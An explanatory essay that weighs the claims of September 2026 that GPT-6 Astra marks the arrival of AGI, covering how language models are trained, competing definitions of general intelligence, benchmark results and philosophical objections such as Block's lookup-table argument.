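# Do current AI systems have general intelligence, or do they recombine what they have learned, and why does it matter for risk?

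## The dispute and the systems it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to deal with problems of almost any kind, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program, by contrast, can deal only with chess. People argued for decades about whether anyone could build such a general system, and in September 2026 the general news reported claims that someone had. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text. They usually train it further by trial and reward, and often run it as an agent that operates software. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that he ended the briefing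 with the phrase quoted in the headline. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman had hedged, calling it "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun and reasonable to call Astra the first such model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He said he had once expected a single big moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. Before the launch, he was even vaguer about which model would cross most people's threshold, saying it might be the previous one, Astra or the next one (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). OpenAI did not adopt the term on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, where "AGI" appears only in the names of benchmarks.

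Huang did not hedge, and he has a large financial stake in the matter. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web pointed out in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That is a reason to want other evidence, though it does not make him wrong. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counted two earlier announcements by Huang. In the more recent one, in March, Huang took AGI to mean an AI that can create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not define the term.

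Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models were astounding but still fell well short of a well-educated adult. Halperin had just asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is one anecdote about an older model, but many doubters have this kind of experience in mind.

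In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian researchers doubted the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", a prediction anyone can check. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the claim could not yet be tested, because AGI has no stable definition and a benchmark score shows only strength on that benchmark. A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, took a view close to Johnson's. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

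Astra is no longer the newest model. OpenAI dropped a planned GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. By December 2026 its current model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the main rivals were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. All of these are language models made in broadly the same way, so the dispute that Astra set off applies to them too.

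### The two positions

One side holds that current models already have general intelligence. A single network can write software, analyze a contract, converse in dozens of languages, contribute to new theorems about prime numbers, and handle requests that nobody prepared it for. Proponents say this breadth is what "general" has always meant, and they see the remaining failures as gaps in a general ability, like the gaps people have. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to well before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

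The other side holds that the models recombine the enormous stock of human ideas they learned in training. They do this quickly and with great skill, and sometimes reach results that no person had reached. But people also created those ideas. They formed concepts that nobody had given them, and they learned unfamiliar things from very little experience. Doubters think that general intelligence includes those abilities and that good test results do not show them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus summarize the view in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*: "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence". Ben Goertzel, an early promoter of the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

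Both sides can agree that a machine's proof is correct or that its program works, but they disagree about what the machine must have done to produce it. To judge that, one has to know how the machine was made.

### How developers make a model

A neural network is a very long chain of multiplications and additions. Its output depends on its input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Big models have many billions of weights, though OpenAI has not published Astra's size or architecture. The weights start out random, so the output is random too, and training changes the weights.

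In the longest stage, pretraining, the network learns next-token prediction. A program cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text runs "The capital of Australia is" and continues with "Canberra". If the network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is −ln 0.02, about 3.9. At a probability of 0.9 it would have been about 0.1. Over a whole text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training tries to make this sum small:

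L(w) = − Σ ln p_w(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here w stands for the weights and p_w for the probabilities they produce. For each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the penalty, then changes the weights accordingly.

A network that can add will predict the number after an equals sign better than one that can only guess, even though the formula has no term for knowledge or reasoning. Agüera y Arcas argues that next-word prediction is a special task because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Much of the dispute is about how much knowledge it takes, and what kind.

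A newly pretrained network continues text. If it receives a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So developers next train it on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. A common method sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developers then adjust the LLM's weights so that its answers score higher, while keeping it fairly close to where it started. This training gets the LLM to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

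Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at the same problem, usually writing out a long stretch of reasoning before each answer, and the program checks the results. If three attempts in sixty-four succeed, training changes the weights to make token sequences like those three more probable. No person wrote the successful reasoning, so "it predicts what a human would have written" is not an adequate description of a current model. But training can only reward attempts the model has made, so the model must already be good enough to succeed occasionally. People on both sides of the dispute cite one or the other of these facts.

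Developers mix and repeat these stages, and people do less of the marking than they used to. Fried reported that other models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

### The model in use

After training, developers normally freeze the weights. Everything else a running model can use is in its context window, the text that the network can take in at one time. This includes instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the model's own written reasoning. The window can be large; OpenAI tested whether Astra could find planted items in contexts of up to a million tokens. But when a conversation ends, the window empties and the weights remain unchanged.

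Developers turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness. When the model outputs a command in an agreed format, the harness carries it out, for example by running code, searching the web or clicking a button. It then adds the result to the context window so that the model can continue. A long task repeats this loop many times. Earlier agents mostly needed a purpose-built connection to each application. Astra can work from the screen with the ordinary controls, much as a person does, and Brockman considered this ability the most important part of the release.

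Models remember things across a long task by writing them down. Until recently, the usual method was compaction. When the context window filled up, the model wrote a summary and continued from that, losing details each time, such as why a particular fix had failed. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can instead keep running notes and search its earlier windows for things the notes left out. People disagree about whether this counts as learning. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need continual learning, meaning a model that keeps learning while in use. Brockman replied that it made little difference to him whether a memory was stored in the weights or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapted to the person using it.

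So when people judge "the model", it is not always clear whether they are judging the weights alone or the weights with their harness, tools and notes. The harness can make a large difference. On Astra's launch day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, published two widely different scores for the same weights in two different harnesses.

### Recalling, interpolating and generalizing

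A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from, with their frequencies. OpenAI outlines Astra's training distribution in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a form for the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI chose the highest range on the form for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The true amounts could be much larger.

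Web pages, gathered between about 2013 and May 2026, make up only part of the training data. OpenAI also used material from private partners, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex subject to users' privacy settings, and examples of office work that it had experienced professionals create. Earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the data, and specialized models may have supplied examples for subjects and formats where ordinary ones are scarce. A task that looks unusual to an outsider may therefore be well within the training distribution. Outsiders cannot easily check, because OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and none of the private ones.

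Whether a problem falls inside or outside the range of a model's training examples matters because the model can reach a right answer in several ways. Suppose the training text contains many worked additions of numbers up to four digits long. If 212 + 305 = 517 is in the text, a model can recall it. If 2,118 + 3,047 is missing, a model can interpolate, that is, fill in the gap from the similar sums around it. The text contains nothing similar to the sum of two forty-digit numbers, so a model needs something that works like the rule for carrying digits to add them correctly. A model that does so has generalized beyond its examples.

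People use "generalization" in different senses, which causes confusion. In machine learning, it often means any success on examples that were not in the training data, including interpolation. In the argument over AGI, people usually mean success outside the training distribution, which is much harder.

With sums, one can count the digits to see how far a new problem is from those a model trained on. Text has no comparable measure. Two questions can share nearly all their words and need quite different reasoning. Contracts and limericks are both common, but a rental contract written in limericks is rare, and researchers disagree about whether a model that writes a good one has interpolated or done something more. To decide, they need to know or control what the model trained on, as well as whether its answer is right.

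### What people have meant by AGI

In the 1990s, during one of the field's recurrent slumps in funding and confidence, a small group of researchers wanted to return to building machines that could think about anything. Goertzel recalled to Musser that if you talked that way, "people thought you were a nutcase". The group adopted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in protest, to distinguish their goal from narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess. They expected machines to surpass the human level eventually, since they saw nothing special about that level, but a machine didn't have to surpass it to count as "general".

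As companies and investors adopted the term AGI, its meaning shifted. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires more than generality, because the systems must also outperform people. Agüera y Arcas complains that many who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Some have given up on the term. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that it has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit those who profit from it. Information Age reported that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

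It is easier to judge whether current systems have general intelligence if we set aside superintelligence and consciousness. Generality depends on the range of tasks a system can do, not on whether it does them at a superhuman level. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first LLMs, in Musser's comparison, were barely articulate yet general, though doubters would dispute that they were general. An ordinary adult has general intelligence without being superintelligent. So a model that beats the best mathematicians is not necessarily general, and one that loses to an expert may still be.

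General intelligence, in the sense the two sides dispute, concerns what a system can do and learn. Whether the system is conscious, meaning that it has any experience at all, is a separate question. Most people believe that a mouse can suffer but don't credit it with general intelligence, and a machine that could learn any task while feeling nothing is at least conceivable.

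## What general intelligence means, and how current systems fare under each definition

Even setting aside superintelligence and consciousness, researchers use several definitions of general intelligence. All involve a broad range of tasks, but they differ on which tasks count, how well a system must do them and how much help it may have. Researchers can therefore agree on all of GPT-6 Astra's test results and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

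### Achieving goals in many environments

The most precise definition is older than LLMs. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions, then broadly defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed that definition as a formula.

They describe every task as an exchange. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds and switch. An agent that does well in many such games has to learn as it plays.

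The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^{−K(μ)} · V(π, μ)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the agent's score. The agent π is any rule that gives the probability of each action after a given history. An environment μ is likewise a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

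The factor 2^{−K(μ)} sets how much each environment counts. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so one environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as about a million with 30-bit descriptions. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be wrong on an intelligence test.

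Under this formula, the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher because it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score, however, because K is uncomputable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on an estimate but conceded that building a practical test was not straightforward. K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice, but a constant of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight a millionfold.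 *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

So Astra has no universal intelligence score. It would surely rank far above Deep Blue, because it can make some progress in many more environments. But the formula has no threshold above which an agent becomes "general", so it can support a claim that Astra is more general than another system, but not that AGI has arrived.

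### Breadth and level of performance

A system's breadth and its level of performance can vary independently. Making a pocket calculator better at arithmetic would not make it more general, and the first LLMs could be broad without being good at any particular task.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper known for its "levels of AGI", made a grid from these two dimensions. Legg is one of the authors. These are their levels, with examples from 2023:

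| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
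| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The grid also has a level 0 for things that are not AI, such as calculators. The percentiles are relative only to people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is literate adults who are fluent in English. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. These include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical work.

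In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that the LLMs of the day were already AGIs. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count. Yet they classified the same models as "Emerging AGI". The two sides agreed on what the models could do but disagreed about which level of performance should be called simply "AGI". Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier authors had meant by the term.

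Their definition of generality also limits how independent the two dimensions are. They measure breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level, so how general a system is depends on the level chosen. Astra is very broad if that level is an unskilled person's, but much narrower if it is the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

It is hard to say which row Astra belongs in. The AGI Society's comparison of 10 September 2026 lists OpenAI's results for Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line. Astra got 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office processes. None of these figures is a percentile of skilled adults, so 59.3% could be above or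 below what a typical professional would get. Learning in unfamiliar settings does have a human baseline, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra mostly needed fewer actions than people.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left open which tasks a test should include and how many of them a system must pass. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) starts to fill this gap with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities an AGI should match, and says the field still lacks empirical grounding. There is a reasonable case that Astra is a Competent AGI that is Superhuman at some tasks, but nobody has yet tested it against skilled adults on a representative range of tasks.

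### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and deep as those of a well-educated adult. It uses psychologists' existing list of human cognitive abilities, each of which already has tests. The paper's 33 authors include Marcus, the critic of LLMs, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

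Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. For over a century, researchers have given people large collections of tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten abilities for machines and gave each of them 10% of the total:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
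|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One tests reasoning with a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 scored zero on this task. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before.

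Astra and its current rivals seem to have no published scores. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a frontier model from the 2025 table. But the scoring rules allow a partial estimate. Astra cannot outscore GPT-5 in mathematics, because GPT-5 already had the full 10%. That category covers school and college topics up to calculus, so work on research problems adds nothing. Astra has probably gained points in visual processing, since it can operate a computer from the screen, and in on-the-spot reasoning. If it had zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, it would score 90%.

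Whether Astra could get the last 10% depends on what counts as memory. It can keep notes in Codex and search its earlier context windows, so it may well be able to produce yesterday's grocery list. That would satisfy Brockman, but probably not Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe long contexts and search tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a missing ability. Notes work for facts, but in their view they do not replace a memory that keeps absorbing experience over days and weeks. But their definition consists of behavioral tests, so if Astra passes the memory tests with its notes, they must either give it the marks or add tests on which notes are not enough. Such tests are easy to imagine. One could measure whether the system does a job better in its third month than in its first.

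*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standard human tests guarantee a repeatable procedure, but not that a test of reasoning in people also measures reasoning in an AI. A person who solves a standard puzzle has usually not seen thousands like it, while an AI may have. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise examiners to rephrase questions or use new ones. They also warn that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, and many people with degrees have not.

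### Doing most of the work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), separates the definition into three conditions: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and operate with a high degree of autonomy. The definition doesn't require any particular mental ability.

The most direct evidence on these conditions comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published on 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for Astra.

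By OpenAI's definition, Astra is not an AGI. On roughly four projects in five, a client would have been better off with the freelancer. Fable 5.2 scores higher, but still below half, and the charter's word is "outperform", which is stricter than "at least as good". Even a score of 60% would not show that a system meets the definition, because self-contained remote projects are only part of the work people are paid to do. They leave out nursing, plumbing and running a department for five years. The physical jobs may not matter here. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not have physical work in mind.

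The verdict may not last, since the best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. It also conflicts with what Brockman told reporters at the launch. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under the company's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He was evidently not applying the charter's definition.

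The economic definition probably doesn't measure intelligence. Morris and colleagues observe that some tasks that take intelligence have no clear market value, and that a capable system may earn nothing because of legal restrictions or because customers won't accept its use. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars and is not intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered a cruder version, which defined AGI as an AI that could make $100 billion in profit. The share of work that machines can do is still the most useful figure for someone planning for unemployment, but it doesn't show whether the machines understand what they are doing or recombine what they have learned.

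### Tests that people proposed in advance

Agreeing on a test beforehand is one way to avoid arguing over definitions later. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks.

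The criteria came from earlier essays by Marcus. In 2022 he proposed five tests of a flexible intelligence: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The bet also includes harder tasks. One reader who commented on the post by Marcus and Brundage objected that three of the tasks call for work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, which is more than general intelligence requires. The objection is fair, since nearly everyone who has general intelligence would fail all three. A system can miss two tasks and still pass, but it would still have to complete at least one of these three.

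On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, and he wanted to see Astra try. He thought the model looked impressive and suspected it would do best where answers can be checked. His tally may have become outdated within days of the launch, when, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI used Astra to formalize a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That task is very close to the last of his 2022 tests.

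A stronger internal OpenAI model had found that proof, and the AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. Its comparison covers tests going back to Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for that game and for a test of whether a program can create something its designers cannot explain. It found no direct evaluation of Astra on some other dimensions. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, would need a robot.

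According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage said that success on at least eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This is a better standard than any single benchmark because the tasks are so different from one another. Still, only two people chose the tasks, and a developer could train for them.

### Uneven ability

Under all these definitions, Astra's results are uneven. It answers nearly all of a set of mathematics problems that most mathematicians could not solve, yet it fails most of the office tasks in AutomationBench. 吴 sees a pattern in which Astra matches or beats people where the rules are clear and the answers checkable, and often fails in long processes with vague goals. Training could explain this, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a difficult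 client is happy.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect such profiles to last. Much like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the use of information to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that it is a single quantity. There are countless kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to sort and weight them. For any proposed formula, another will be about as plausible and give a very different result. They call human intelligence "familiar" because we are used to its particular mixture of strengths and weaknesses, which is also why it seems like one thing to us. AI has a different architecture and history, and they call its mixture "strange".

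The GPT-5 scores bear them out. Let x₁ to x₁₀ be the ten scores as fractions of full marks. A general formula for averaging them is

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^{1/p}

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, 57%. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. With p = ½ GPT-5 gets 49%, and as p approaches 0 the result falls to 0%, because the model has no long-term memory storage. The data don't determine which p is right. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models across a range of exponents because, in people, an extreme deficit in one area usually impairs everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile.

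However, some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it ranks higher under every sensible formula. It makes sense to say that models have become more generally intelligent. But the ranking depends on the weights when one system is better at some things and worse at others, as with Astra and an educated adult.

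People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize this correlation with a general factor, g. A defender of a single scale could cite this as support, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation found in one species need not hold for other minds. Language models do show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many abilities rose together with the computing power used in pretraining. But abilities can rise together from one model to the next while large gaps remain within each model, so we can infer little from Astra's mathematics about how it will handle an office process.

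Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one brilliant result does not establish general intelligence and one bizarre failure does not disprove it, just as optical illusions do not disprove ours. Walsh predicted that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may be right, but a few such failures would not settle whether Astra has general intelligence. Morris and colleagues' stated standard is stricter, since they would deny a system a given level if it could not do tasks that people typically can, but even they doubt that the pass mark should be 100%.

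Some failures matter more than others. An optical illusion rarely stops anyone from finishing a job, but an AI that couldn't retain what it learned last week would have trouble with almost every long project, and would therefore achieve fewer goals in fewer environments. The strange-intelligence argument therefore applies to Astra's isolated blunders, not to a weakness that affects a large share of tasks.

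### What a definition can settle

Once people have chosen a definition of general intelligence, they can partly settle whether Astra meets it by looking up results. Astra and its predecessors qualify if modest ability across a broad range of tasks is enough, but Astra does not qualify if AGI has to outperform people at most paid work. Under definitions between these two, the answer depends on percentiles that nobody has measured and on whether a model's notes count as part of its memory. Much of the public dispute in September 2026 was between people who had chosen different thresholds, so more experiments would not have resolved it.

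We can't learn how a system gets its results by choosing a definition of general intelligence, and most of these definitions leave that question out on purpose. Morris and colleagues made it their first principle to judge capabilities and not processes, though they allowed that better tools for examining the inside of networks might change this. Legg and Hutter likewise place no limits on an agent's internal workings. This is sensible for scoring, since how a system found an answer doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

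How a model produces its answers matters for predicting how it will do on tasks nobody has tested. Two models could have the same score on every benchmark in this section, one because its training data covered those kinds of task thoroughly and the other because it can work out unfamiliar ones. Their performance would differ on the first really new problem. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, therefore builds the speed of learning into his definition of intelligence. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than today's models do. Which of the two models Astra resembles is a factual question about its training and weights.

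## The argument that current models already have general intelligence

We know little about how other people's brains produce their answers, yet we credit those people with general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that we should treat LLMs the same way. The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, and *Nature* published their comment in February. Their argument runs roughly like this:

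1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, since general intelligence is the best explanation of their behavior.
3. Current LLMs give us the same kind of evidence, and often more of it.
4. So we should attribute general intelligence to current LLMs too.

The second premise uses what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. For example, if all the streets in town are wet, it has probably rained, because nothing else would explain that as well.

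Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If "a human" means a composite of the best experts, no actual person qualifies, as Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, explains with approval. Chen and colleagues therefore require breadth across many domains and strong performance within them, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike design.

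Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans. The second, the expert level, includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that we can't demand the third because hardly any human reaches it.

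Philosophers disagreed in the first two comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). The first commenter wrote that LLMs had reached that level more than two years earlier, and the second wrote "No, of course not."

### Do people have one general intelligence?

The first premise has two readings. It could mean that people can deal with a wide range of problems, which is certainly true, or that they do so with a single ability, which is less certain. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and says the answer to the comment's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

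The difference matters because nobody can test every ability. When a stranger talks sensibly about her work, we assume that she can also follow a recipe and learn a new card game. That is reasonable because these abilities go together in people, but they may or may not go together in LLMs.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as test takers and measured how strongly their scores on different benchmarks were correlated. The largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, λ₁, divided by the number of benchmarks, K, gives the share of the variation in scores that a single general factor accounts for. With five benchmarks, this share would be 100% if the scores were perfectly correlated and 20% if they were uncorrelated. For the 19 models with complete results, λ₁ was 4.50, which gives a share of 90%, compared with 40–60% for typical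 human test batteries.

This would seem to make LLMs more uniformly intelligent than people, but much of the correlation may arise because models improved at everything over time. When Krakauer looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks, the share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and only 64% for those released from September 2024 on, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The last group contained just four models, so he doesn't treat the fall as established. If it is real, a recent model's success in mathematics is weaker evidence of its other abilities than an older model's was, which would fit Astra's uneven results.

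So the first premise holds if it means only that people can handle a wide range of problems. But we can't simply assume, as we can with a person, that a model that does well on a sample of tasks will do well on the rest.

### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the second premise in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He pointed out that a large enough lookup table could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers, and that no one would call it intelligent.

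*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) presents the best-known version of this thought experiment. In it, a huge team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in an hour and stores in a machine only those in which the second party's remarks are all sensible. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its next sentence, B. When the person answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and continues in the same way. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

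Block imagined a machine that would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever anyone typed, because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. He thought it therefore had "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

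That refutes the definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that sensible behavior is good evidence of intelligence. Maudlin thinks this claim fails too, because we should consider everything we know about where the behavior came from. A glance is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but we should look more closely if we know that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit. Engineers built LLMs largely out of human text, so the same caution applies to them.

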